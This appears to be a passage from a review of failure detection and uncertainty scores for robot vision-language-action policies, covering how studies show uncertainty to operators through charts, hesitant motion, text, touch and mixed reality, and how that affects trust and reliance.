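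Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that the usual scores don't reliably detect novelty either. A feature-based score measures whether the network's features look unusual, and an uncertainty score measures whether its output is split between the classes it was trained on. One network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, but not dogs, and its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance therefore separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54. Uncertainty scores did badly too. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, they accepted over 60 per cent of new ones on average.

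According to Li and colleagues, ensembles don't solve this problem because epistemic uncertainty concerns which known answer is right. It shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and in their experiment it became worse at detecting new images. By the same reasoning, several policies trained on a million mugs might agree closely even on how to handle a wine glass.

The evidence for both critiques comes mainly from image classifiers, and the worst cases they describe may be less common in robots. Keller and colleagues' scores detected many changes almost perfectly, and policies built on large pretrained models may preserve more distinctions than a small classifier does. But scale helps only slowly. Li and colleagues estimated that, even for the largest model they tested, no score computed from its features could reach an AUROC of 0.95 at separating familiar images from new but similar ones.

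Another reply is to redefine the task. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers an alternative definition in which the aim is to find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This removes the conflict from the definition but does not change what a distance in feature space measures.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) also changes the method. It gives the robot a policy with a guaranteed limit on its expected cost in familiar environments, and its detector responds only to changes that affect the task. The detector needs a handful of trials, so it can help decide whether a robot is ready for a new kitchen, but its result comes too late for the first cup the robot handles there.

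The most practical reply is to keep novelty detectors and add other monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compares monitors for a vision system that helps aircraft land. The OOD monitor rejected some images that the system handled well, but it caught more of the errors caused by corrupted images than a monitor designed to detect errors directly. Combining different types of monitor gave nearly the sum of their separate gains. Guérin and colleagues therefore seem right about how to judge a monitor, but that doesn't make novelty useless as a warning.

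### What a good correlation can hide

Keller and colleagues also tested how much their scores add to a much simpler measure, the number of demonstrations the policy had seen for each task. The table shows how closely each score tracked the failure rate across ten tasks and how well it separated failures from successes within a task.

| Score | Rank correlation across tasks | AUROC within a task |
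|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kernel score, vision and language part | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Kernel score, close to the action output | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The demonstration count predicted success across tasks at least as well as any score. At the start of the experiment, the policy had demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70 to 88 per cent of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups would appear to predict success very well.

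An operator who supervises a single task already knows which task it is and needs to know which attempts will fail. The number of demonstrations is the same for every attempt at a task, so its AUROC within a task is 0.50 by definition, which is chance. The best score reached 0.61, so a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one at the same task only about 61 times in 100.

Part of the reason is that the outcomes themselves were hard to predict. After the policy had learned from additional demonstrations, about 44 per cent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position. If an arm failed 60 per cent of the time from half of its starting positions and 40 per cent from the other half, a score that identified the two halves perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.60. A within-task figure of 0.61 may therefore be closer to the best possible result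 than it looks, although that doesn't make it more useful to the operator.

The same kernel score did better when there was a definite change to detect. A further experiment used policies trained on all ten tasks and added 12 changes, such as a blacked-out wrist camera or a reworded instruction. The score's within-task AUROC rose to 0.79, compared with 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement. The researchers chose the changes themselves, so an operator shouldn't expect 0.79 in ordinary use, but the result is still good evidence that the score can do more than recognise an unpractised task.

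There is also no count for a task or scene the robot has never encountered, so a score may be valuable there even if it merely reproduces the count where one exists.

### Comparing a detector with a clock

Elapsed time can also make a detector look better than it is. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced FIPER's scores with a clock that used no camera, joint or action data. The paper set the clock's threshold the same way as FIPER's and tested it on the same rollouts.

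A clock that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps can detect failures well because successful rollouts usually end when the task is done, while failed ones continue until time runs out. In one example, a successful rollout of pushing a chair under a table ended at step 16, and a failed one continued to step 48. An alarm at step 24 would classify both correctly without any information about the chair.

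| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Timestep-wise accuracy, FIPER | Timestep-wise accuracy, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Pushing the T-shaped object | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Folding the rope | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Pushing the chair | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

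The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. In a test with another VLA, changing only the rule for when a rollout ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97.

On timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for late alarms, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on the stacking and rope tasks. FIPER's scores therefore contain some early information that a clock doesn't, though how much is less certain. Among rollouts still running after a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data. Li and colleagues don't object to using elapsed time, which is good evidence that a robot is stuck, but an operator can measure it without FIPER.

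### Referral to a stronger policy

Even a correct warning is useful only if someone can do better than the robot. Keller and colleagues tested this without human participants, by passing the cases with the highest scores to a stronger policy that stood in for the operator. That policy began each task from the same starting position, so it never had to take over halfway.

Each score was rated by how much it raised success over random referral, as a share of the gain perfect hindsight would have achieved, so random referral gets 0 and hindsight gets 1. In the first experiment, the stronger policy had trained on all the tasks and succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. When referrals were chosen from all cases, the kernel score reached 0.51 and the demonstration count 0.52. Within single tasks, the kernel score reached only 0.11.

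In the second experiment, the stronger policy's training had included the changes the researchers introduced. The kernel score reached 0.46 within tasks, and the table shows where the improvement came from.

| Situation | Success of the robot's policy | Success of the stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 13% | 58% |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% |
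| Average over all changes | 58% | 71% |
| No change | 79% | 79% |

Under other changes, referral had no benefit. Moving the workspace camera harmed both policies about equally, and when something partly hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the robot's own. A novelty score can't show whether referral would help, because it contains no information about who would take over.

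The same probably applies to people. An operator standing beside the arm can easily work around a dead wrist camera, but a remote operator who relies on that camera may do no better than the policy. The experiment also did not account for the burden of interrupting someone, and a person who takes over in the middle of a grasp has a harder job than a policy that starts from the beginning.

### Confident failure

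A policy can fail in a familiar scene even when its action chunks agree with each other. To catch such failures, Sentinel, the monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. Agia explains that this check must observe the robot for longer, since a robot that is making no progress may look normal at any given moment. The operator therefore gets the warning late, which is tolerable if the arm is hovering above the cup but not if it is pushing the cup off the shelf.

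*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two detectors that need little compute. One measures how unusual the features in the policy's last layer are, and the other how much each new action chunk differs from the unused part of the previous one. Each did well on some real-robot tasks and badly on others, so raising an alarm when either detector did was more reliable than using one alone. But a failure with familiar features and consistent plans would trigger neither. On a task with cups, the combination scored only 0.63 with the π0.5 policy, on a measure that combines false alarms and missed failures and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

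Novelty scores can detect some confident failures. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that reached without hesitating for a bottle of salad dressing the researchers had removed, and closed its gripper on empty air. In Keller and colleagues' simulations, removing the target object during an attempt raised the kernel score, with an AUROC of 0.89, so a novelty score could have helped detect the missing bottle.

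*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) also tries to get a better signal from the policy itself. It estimates task progress from the policy's internal features, on the theory that the estimate should stagnate once the policy is no longer advancing the task. The estimate distinguished disturbed attempts from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, compared with 0.92 on new tasks for a version of SAFE. It might not help with an empty gripper if the policy's features still indicate that the gripper is holding the cup.

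*CalVLA* (2026) trains the policy's own confidence on whether its attempts succeeded. This confidence separated failures from successes better than several alternatives that left the policy unchanged, but the policy succeeded less often on average. The method is therefore worthwhile only if the operator can make up for the additional failures.

### Errors that the monitor shares

Most of these scores use the same network that chooses the actions, so a mistake in the network can affect both. Drawing more actions doesn't remove it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, divide the error of an action into a systematic part *b* and a random part with variance *v*. If a computer averages *K* actions sampled for the same instruction, the expected squared error is

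b² + v/K

Suppose the arm aims 3 cm to the left of the cup, with a random error of about 2 cm. A single action has an expected squared error of 9 + 4 = 13 cm². Averaging four sampled actions reduces this to 9 + 1 = 10 cm², but averaging more can never bring it below 9 cm². The spread among the samples reflects only the random error, so it does not reveal the 3 cm offset.

Li and colleagues found this pattern when they reworded instructions for OpenVLA. The policy succeeded in 85.6 per cent of attempts with the exact instruction from its training and in 47.6 per cent with a paraphrase. Sampling four actions for the paraphrase and carrying out the most central one raised success to only 58.0 per cent. Using whichever of three paraphrases the policy was most confident in gave 57.6 per cent. When they added the original instruction as a fourth option, the policy was most confident in it only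 37 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A person later judged that about a third of the paraphrases had changed the task, but excluding them didn't alter the results much.

A separate model can make the same kind of mistake. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) discusses safety filters that use a learned world model to steer a robot away from danger. Such a filter may confidently classify a risky situation as safe if the world model's training data contained nothing like it. The paper therefore treats high epistemic uncertainty in the world model as a possible danger. This worked in simulation and on a real arm, but it depends on the world model's uncertainty being high in unfamiliar situations. A sensor independent of any learned network, such as a force sensor in the gripper, would be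 a useful additional check.

### Sure of the wrong goal

A robot can also carry out the wrong task well. Li, Tan and colleagues gave policies the instruction for a different task in the same scene and recorded how often they completed the scene's usual task anyway. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, fetched the usual object 96 per cent of the time even though the instruction named another. In a group where only the instruction identified the task, it never completed the usual one. The original OpenVLA relied on the instruction in every group, so not all VLAs have this fault.

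*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that policies given no instruction still mostly reached for the object they had been trained with in that scene. The policy in *LIBERO-PRO* made almost the same movement when its instruction was replaced with random letters. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a policy chose the wrong object and then followed it competently when it moved, although close tracking is normally a sign that a robot is working well.

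If an operator asks for the glass and the arm fetches the mug it has practised with, the scene and instruction may both be familiar and the sampled movements may all agree. Scores that respond to unfamiliar combinations of instruction and scene can detect an instruction that names a missing object, but they may miss this error because both objects are on the table.

Better training can address part of this problem. After Li, Tan and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on reworded instructions, paraphrases no longer reduced its success, and it still relied on the instruction. An operator could also benefit from seeing the robot's goal. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* identified the task a policy was carrying out from its internal state in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 of 45 from the wording of the instruction. Quartey's system makes the goal explicit from the start by turning the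 instruction into a list of constraints that a person can inspect before the robot moves. That seems the better approach for this kind of error, because a person who sees the goal "pick up the mug" can correct it immediately if it is wrong, but can do little with a confidence score of 0.95.

### One number for several causes

Scores meant to measure the same thing can also differ in which attempts they rate as most uncertain. Keller and colleagues' kernel score and velocity-field disagreement both estimate epistemic uncertainty. At the start of the experiment, they ranked all the cases similarly, with a correlation of 0.81, but within tasks the correlation was only about 0.26. The two scores therefore singled out different attempts, and the outcomes varied too much to show which score's ranking was more useful.

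Uncertainty scores also do a poor job of distinguishing situations that need different responses. Li, Lu and colleagues compared familiar photographs with several correct labels to photographs of new things. The scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The equivalent for a robot arm would be a score that poorly distinguishes a shelf with two free places from an unfamiliar glass.

Researchers usually try to fix this by adding information to the score. Besides scoring each input separately, they have tried checking separately for each type of problem. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes between unfamiliar images, ambiguous language and a mismatch between the two, then decides whether the robot should act, reason further or stop. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) adds a label to the failure score,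 such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or no progress. A label like "failed grasp" would narrow down where the operator should look, but it wouldn't explain why the grasp failed.

### The cup again

Suppose the arm has stopped beside the wine glass and the display shows only an uncertainty score of 0.8. The operator's four questions then have these answers:

1. **What will the robot do next?** The score gives no answer.
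2. **Will it succeed?** The score gives a partial answer if the engineers know how often attempts at this task failed after a similar score.
3. **Why is it in trouble?** The score gives no answer, and the arm may not be in trouble at all.
4. **What help does it need?** The score suggests at most that somebody should look, and it doesn't indicate whether the operator would do any better than the robot.

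## Ways of showing uncertainty to people

A poor display can lose some of the information in a score, and even a good one can't add information missing from the score. The designer has to choose a cue, such as a chart, a pressure or a pause, and a rule that turns each score into a strength of that cue. The operator then has to notice the cue, judge its strength and know what the uncertainty is about. In most studies of displays, the researchers made up the scores. These studies can test whether people can read a display, but they can't show how people would cope with the errors that real scores sometimes contain.

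### Numbers and charts

A number shows the score exactly, but the operator has to learn what counts as high unless the display converts the score into a percentile or a past success rate. A chart is less precise, but people can read it at a glance.

In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) compared three charts with three kinds of hesitant movement. They showed 60 people online videos of a robot arm picking up boxes of pills. Each person saw one type of display and had to say whether the robot's confidence was low, high or 100 per cent.

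| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Icon array | 79% |
| Bar | 77% |
| Gauge | 71% |
| Waiting before the pick-up and moving slowly after it | 67% |
| Waiting only | 66% |
| Moving slowly only | 51% |

The icon array showed 100 small pill boxes, one white box for each percentage point of confidence and the rest dark grey. At 98 per cent confidence, 80 per cent of viewers read it correctly, compared with 20 per cent for the bar and 30 per cent for the gauge. A bar that is 98 per cent full probably looks full, while two dark boxes among white ones stand out. With about ten viewers per display, the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence that one display works better than another.

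For the main experiment, 36 people packed medicine together with a real arm. They were to imagine that a mishap at the factory had damaged some of the pills. The arm put a suspect box into each package and showed how confident it was that the pills were fine. The participant added a safe box and decided whether to ship the package or send it for more tests. Half of the participants saw the icon array on a phone attached to the gripper. The other half had only the arm's movements, which followed two rules for a confidence *c* between 0 and 1:

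waiting time = 6(1 − c) seconds and travel time = 10 − 5c seconds

At 19 per cent confidence, the arm hovered over the box for almost 5 seconds and took 9 seconds to carry it to the package. At 100 per cent, it didn't hover, and the journey took 5 seconds. The researchers scripted all the confidence values, and participants could not check them against the pills.

Most people in the movement group recognised the waiting as hesitation. The group shipped an average of 7.0 of every 10 packages, compared with 4.7 in the icon group. Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only when the robot was 100 per cent confident. In the session where it always was, 12 of the 18 people in the movement group shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of the 18 in the icon group. The movement group's better result in that session may reflect its tendency to ship more packages in general. Schömbs and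 colleagues take this tendency as a sign of less caution, which seems right.

The interviews show that the movements conveyed less detail about the robot's confidence than the icons did. People in the movement group remembered the robot as either confident or not, whereas many in the icon group had set themselves a threshold, often between 90 and 95 per cent. Six of the 18 people in the icon group changed their minds about a package while the robot was fully confident, and nobody in the movement group did. Several people were suspicious of a robot that was always 100 per cent sure. Their suspicion was sensible, since they couldn't check the robot's accuracy, and it is a reason for designers to be careful with perfect scores.

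Ratings of trust and transparency didn't differ significantly between the two displays, so the choice of display changed what people did more than how they felt about the robot. After the session, participants estimated the robot's average confidence, which was 100 per cent. The icon group's answers averaged 76 per cent and the movement group's 88. But the question asked for the robot's average "uncertainty", so some people may have correctly answered 0, which makes it hard to say which group understood more.

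### Hesitant motion

Movement needs no screen, and an operator who is watching the arm will see it anyway. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, tried to express more than one degree of hesitation with it. They split the gripper's velocity **v** into a part along the straight line to the target and a part across it. If **ĝ** is the direction of the target, the gripper approaches it at the speed

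ρ = **v** · **ĝ**

The gripper is advancing toward the target when ρ is positive and retreating when ρ is negative. When ρ is zero, the gripper is either pausing or circling the target at a constant distance, as if to look at it from another side. Bector and colleagues use movement toward or away from the target to express how committed the robot is to the task, and circling to express how much it is still checking. They also add a shiver, which moves the arm's joints but leaves the gripper in place.

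From these elements they built four movements and showed them as animations to 55 people, who chose from six descriptions.

| Intended state | Movement | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach with one pause | 47 |
| Curious | Approach with two pauses and sideways looks of 20 degrees | 29 |
| Hesitant | Slow approach with five pauses and three retreats of 5 cm | 34 |
| Fearful | Approach with four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 |

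For each animation, people most often chose the intended answer. But all four animations played side by side, so people could work out some answers by elimination, a limitation noted in the paper. Thirteen people mistook the curious movement for hesitant, and 14 mistook the hesitant one for fearful. The first mistake would matter to an operator, because a robot looking at the cup from another side may need no help, while one that keeps backing away from it may be stuck.

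Bector and colleagues also changed one feature at a time. Of the 55 people, 54 found the movement more hesitant when the robot retreated five times instead of once. Longer pauses made the hesitant movement look more hesitant and the fearful one more fearful, so a pause can show how uncertain the robot is but not whether it is hesitant or fearful. Thirteen of the 20 changes had a clear effect. A stronger shiver and a faster retreat did not, perhaps because they were too small or too brief to notice in a video.

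The researchers designed these movements by hand, and no robot's uncertainty score controlled them. People learned to name a state, but that doesn't tell them what the robot is uncertain about. Hesitation would also be harder to recognise on a working robot, because ordinary corrections and oscillations can look much the same. Signalling also takes time. At 19 per cent confidence, the arm in the pill experiment spent almost 9 seconds longer on each box than at full confidence. Adding a retreat might cause problems by moving the wrist camera to a view that the demonstrations don't cover.

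### Text and lights on the machine

Text can tell people what the robot is uncertain about if they see it and the wording is clear. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared text with uneven braking as ways for a driverless car to show its confidence. Twenty-six people wearing virtual-reality headsets crossed a street at night in front of the car, once in each of four conditions. In two conditions, the car braked smoothly and a screen on its front displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90 or 20 per cent. In the other two, the car showed no such text and braked unevenly. It slowed to 4 metres per second, sped up to 6 and then stopped to express high confidence, and slowed to 2, sped up to 7 and then stopped to express low confidence. In all four conditions, the car projected a green zebra crossing onto the road once it had stopped.

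Participants found the text easier to notice and more intuitive than the braking, and they felt safer with it and trusted the car more. On average, they even judged the car with text showing 20 per cent confidence to be more confident than the high-confidence car without text. The comparison somewhat favoured the text, because even the high-confidence car braked unevenly, and a car that speeds up towards a pedestrian looks uncertain.

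The text did less well in the interviews. Nobody had explained the displays beforehand. Seven people took the percentage to be the car's confidence and six took it to be how accurately the car had detected them, but four thought it was the battery level. The percentage was supposed to cover both the car's reading of the pedestrian's intentions and its decision to give way, which two words and a number can't explain. One participant only wanted to know whether it was safe to cross. Seven people recognised the uneven braking as hesitation or uncertainty, while others suspected a system error or thought the car kept changing its mind.

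Luo and colleagues scripted the percentages, and the car stopped every time. They report ratings and interviews but not whether people made better decisions about when to cross. The study therefore shows that people felt better with text, but gives only limited evidence that they understood more. A robot arm with "20%" on its gripper would have the same problem as the car, but an operator can learn once what the number refers to.

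In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave more information to people with no training. They built what looked like a delivery robot and, at three places on a university campus, let it get stuck in front of a puddle with leaves. When it stopped, two lenses on its body opened like binoculars. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the obstacle highlighted in colour, a description of the problem and a request for help. Two researchers secretly steered the robot and chose its replies, so the uncertainty was staged.

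About 13,000 people walked past in 15.5 hours, based on the paper's estimates of foot traffic. Only 29 individuals or groups helped. Twenty-seven of them had looked through the lenses, so the information was clear enough once people found it. Most told the robot it could go on, four cleared the path and two pushed the robot forward.

The main difficulty was getting people to look at the robot. The researchers added a waving flag and later a beep, but the number of helpers stayed between about 1.4 and 2.3 per hour, although the beep made more people glance at the robot. Of the 21 people interviewed who had noticed the robot and moved on, nine hadn't realised that it needed help. Two took the flag for a greeting, and three took the beep for a warning not to bump into the robot. Others understood that it was stuck but thought they shouldn't touch somebody else's property.

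Many of the helpers enjoyed the encounter, and some found the robot cute. Ten said they trusted it more because of its uncertainty, and only one trusted it less. Several believed the robot was learning from their answers, but a researcher was driving it. This trust is weak evidence that people understood the robot, although they clearly understood the puddle. Yu and colleagues hid the picture because they didn't want to pressure passers-by into helping. An operator whose job is to help should see the picture on a screen, because it shows why the robot is having trouble and what help it needs.

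Lights are easier to see from a distance than text, but they can express far less. In *REALM* (2025), lights on a robot's gripper showed the operator directly which kind of help the robot was requesting. They didn't show how uncertain the robot was, and the operator had to learn what each light meant. Ten people tried the system, but the experiment compared it with a different method of sharing control, so the results don't isolate the effect of the lights.

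### Touch

An operator who guides an arm by hand can feel a signal without looking away. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, wrapped an inflatable plastic sleeve around a robot arm and set its air pressure according to the robot's uncertainty *u*, a number between 0 and 1:

pressure = 1 + 2u pounds per square inch

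The sleeve is soft when the robot is certain and firm when it isn't. To test how finely people can read it, the researchers had ten people compare pairs of pressures near the middle of the range. On average, people needed a difference of 0.228 pounds per square inch to pick the higher pressure three times out of four. By the formula, this corresponds to about 11 percentage points of uncertainty, so people can feel the difference between 50 and 70 per cent but will often miss a difference between 50 and 55. They could also take their time, and in a follow-up test they spent more than ten seconds on each pressure.

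The first experiment with a robot used the uncertainty of a real learned policy. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues trained the policy on five demonstrations of each task but cut out either the beginning or the end, so they knew where it should be uncertain. Ten people then guided the arm through three tasks with each of three displays: a percentage on a screen, an inflatable pad on the table and the sleeve. On the first pass they tried to find the part the policy hadn't learned, and on the second they demonstrated only that part.

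People needed less time for the second demonstration with the sleeve than with either of the other displays, and their demonstrations reduced the policy's uncertainty more. But they weren't significantly better at finding the missing part with the sleeve than with the screen. It seems that the sleeve and the screen were about equally informative, but that the sleeve's information was easier to use during the movement. The researchers measured improvement by the policy's own uncertainty, so the robot wouldn't necessarily have done the tasks better.

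A single pressure can't show what the robot is uncertain about. In a second experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm through a pretend welding job, and the display indicated whether they should pay attention to the tool's height, its angle or its distance from the edge of the table. The researchers had set these prompts in advance. One version used three sleeves, one for each prompt, on different parts of the arm. Another had three narrow rings side by side, repeated at several places, so people could feel all three signals with one hand.

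In a test without a robot, people correctly identified the firmest of three signals 96 per cent of the time when the signals were far apart, compared with 93 per cent when they were closer together. On the robot arm, however, people's demonstrations improved less with the separate sleeves than with the rings, because they had to keep letting go of one sleeve to feel the others. Demonstrations improved about as much with a screen as with the rings, but the screen took longer because people stopped to look at it. Eight of the 12 people liked the rings best, four the screen and none the separate sleeves. The study by Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues is good evidence that touch saves time, but not that it explains more than a screen does.

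### Mixed reality and guiding forces

A mixed-reality headset can show a robot's uncertainty at the object it concerns. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) suggests that a robot unsure which object a person means could mark all the candidates in the person's view and let them choose. It could also show its confidence before an action that it can't undo. The paper doesn't test either use with robots. For the arm with two free places on the shelf, the operator would learn more from two outlines than from a score of 0.8. The operator would still have to learn whether a faint outline means an unlikely choice or poor visibility.

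Some evidence suggests that showing hidden information in this way can help people control a robot. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) showed operators the normally hidden position towards which the controller was pulling a remote arm. Seventeen people completed lifting tasks 24 per cent faster with the display, but it made no difference when they slid objects. The target position is known, though, and people may find an uncertain quantity harder to use.

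Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, combine a headset with touch and sound, and also let the uncertainty change who controls the robot. Their robot is an arm on a platform that hangs from a crane, and one of its jobs is to close industrial valves. The operator works at a distance by moving a second arm, which transmits forces back to the hand. A neural network locates the valve by matching measurements from a 3D sensor to a model of the site. The system then pulls the arm towards the valve, and the operator feels this pull as guidance. The total force on the robot is

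F = αF_human + (1 − α)F_guidance

The share α is normally ½. If the network's uncertainty about the position exceeds a threshold, α becomes 1 and the guidance disappears. The researchers set the threshold at the upper limit of the uncertainty under normal conditions. The headset shows the current α, the uncertainty, and a 3D view of the robot and its surroundings. The operator can override the change in α with a foot pedal.

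The hand receives only a yes-or-no signal, because the guidance is either on or off. The guidance pulls in proportion to the distance from the estimated target, which makes the signal ambiguous, because the operator feels no pull either when the arm has reached that target or when the system has switched the guidance off. The operator then has to check the headset to find out which has happened.

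Fifteen people with little or no remote-control experience used the system to grasp a valve. They rated their own workload, and lower ratings are better.

| Equipment | Successful attempts | Average time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video on a monitor | 13 of 15 | 160 s | 11.6 |
| Headset and force feedback, no guidance | 14 of 15 | 149 s | 11.7 |
| Headset, force feedback and guidance | 15 of 15 | 62 s | 7.4 |

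Nearly all of the improvement came with the guidance. The headset and force feedback alone saved 11 seconds on average, a small amount given that individual times varied by more than 100 seconds.

In a second comparison, the researchers made perception fail by adding noise to the sensor data. All 15 people still succeeded with SPIRIT, but only 6 did when the faulty guidance stayed on. To protect the hardware, the researchers imitated the faulty guidance by shaking the target back and forth ten times per second. The uncertainty came from a real network, but one that locates objects rather than a policy that chooses actions, and the failures were artificial. The result strongly supports switching off unreliable guidance. However, the switch is automatic, so people could have benefited from it without looking at the uncertainty display.

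Participants also rated their own awareness on a scale from 1 to 8. They gave the headset 6.8 and the force feedback 6.3 for helping them follow the shifts of control. They gave lower ratings for knowing what the robot was doing (5.1) and anticipating what it would do next (5.2). Lee and colleagues conclude that these answers validate the interface. That conclusion goes too far, because people can find a display helpful without understanding the robot any better. The researchers could test whether showing uncertainty improves understanding by keeping the automatic switch, hiding the uncertainty from half of the operators, and asking all of them during the task what the robot is about to do.

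## Effects on operators' trust and supervision

A robot's stated confidence improves supervision only if it leads operators to step in more often when the robot is about to fail and less often when it isn't. Most experiments on this question used simulated vehicles or scripted robots, so their results carry over only partly to live scores from learned policies.

### Appropriate reliance

An operator relies on a robot by leaving it in control or following its advice. Reliance is appropriate when the robot will do the job at least as well as the operator would, taking the operator's time into account. Overreliance means leaving the robot in control when the operator should step in, such as when its gripper is closing on a wine glass it can't hold. Underreliance means taking over when the robot would have managed, for instance because it seemed to waver between two free places on the shelf.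 Wolff (2022), in *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, uses the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for these errors.

Trust is an attitude that influences reliance, which is a behaviour. People who trust a robot more tend to leave it in control more often, which reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Suppose an arm would drop 20 of 100 cups. If a display persuades the operator to trust the arm completely, the operator will let it handle every cup and 20 will break. A better display would lower trust before those 20 attempts and raise it before the other 80, and average trust might hardly change. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, repeat an earlier recommendation that appropriate trust matters more than high trust. Some researchers still treat low trust as the main problem. *Self-assessment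 in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), for example, aims to increase trust, though by matching it to an accurate assessment of what the machine can do.

How much an operator should rely on a robot also depends on the operator's own skill. A robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is the better choice for someone who would succeed half the time, but not for an expert who almost never fails.

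### A confidence report before the mission

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether a robot's assessment of its own chances of success helps people decide whether they or the robot should drive. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Obstacles blocked the way, craters ended the mission, and debris threw the robot off course if it was driving itself. The map showed only the area around the robot and the parts it had already explored. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the mission.

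The bonus payments gave operators a reason to use both manual and autonomous control. Each mission started with 5 points. Operators lost all 5 if the robot drove into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each manual move. Making thirty manual moves therefore lost them as many points as aborting, so they could keep more points by letting a capable robot drive.

Before a mission, the computer simulated 100 automatic runs. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a crater and lost 1 for every move. The researchers counted a total of 0 or more as a good result. They converted the 100 totals into a confidence value:

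confidence = 2/(1 + e^q) − 1

Here *q* is the sum of *r* · p(*r*) over the good totals, divided by the same sum over the bad ones, where p(*r*) is the share of runs with total *r*. For example, if 80 of 100 runs reach the goal with a total of 70 and the other 20 end in a crater with −110, *q* is 56/(−22), or about −2.5, and the confidence is 0.85. The participant then saw a sentence such as "The green robot has very good confidence in navigating to the goal". The five labels ranged from "very bad" (below −0.75) to "very good" (0.75 or above).

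The formula as printed can't give a negative value. A robot that fell into a crater in every simulation would get 0, which counts as "fair". But some of the computed reports in the experiment were "bad" or "very bad", so the researchers presumably used a further step that the paper leaves out.

Some participants got these computed reports and others got labels picked at random. Separately, some had a robot that drove well, while others had one that chose about half its moves at random. The researchers didn't tell people which kind they had. Everyone also did missions without any report.

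People failed significantly less often with computed reports than without reports. The effect was moderate (Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, people also aborted more missions when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been missions they gave up. The statistical test also treated 904 missions as independent, although each person did several, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

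To measure how people divided control, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of moves by the robot and by the person:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves)/(robot's moves + person's moves)

The paper measures the balance of control by subtracting the person's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. The result is 1 if the robot makes every move, −1 if the person does, and 0.5 if the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10. People made more of the moves themselves after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones. The paper reports no clear difference between "good" and "very good", or between "bad" and "very bad", so people may have treated the five labels mostly as a yes or a no. Some still used automatic control after a poor report, though much less often.

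Computed reports raised trust slightly, but not significantly. How well the robot drove had a large effect on trust, so people seem to have based it on what they saw the robot do. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a review of this self-assessment method, considers a small rise in trust in a related experiment a good sign, because a large one might only have shown that people like being reassured. This argument is reasonable when performance also improves.

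More worryingly, people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A random "very good" could therefore lead to overreliance, and a random "very bad" to underreliance. An operator who stops watching when the uncertainty score is low would also be relying on the robot too much if the policy were wrong about the wine glass but had low uncertainty.

The computed reports also had the advantage of coming from simulations of the whole map, including craters that the participant couldn't see yet. A robot arm's learned policy usually has no such simulator, and its uncertainty score is a much weaker predictor of success.

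### Novices and the stated confidence

A conference paper by the same three researchers, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), reports better performance, better choices of control and higher trust. It appears to describe the same 155 people, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

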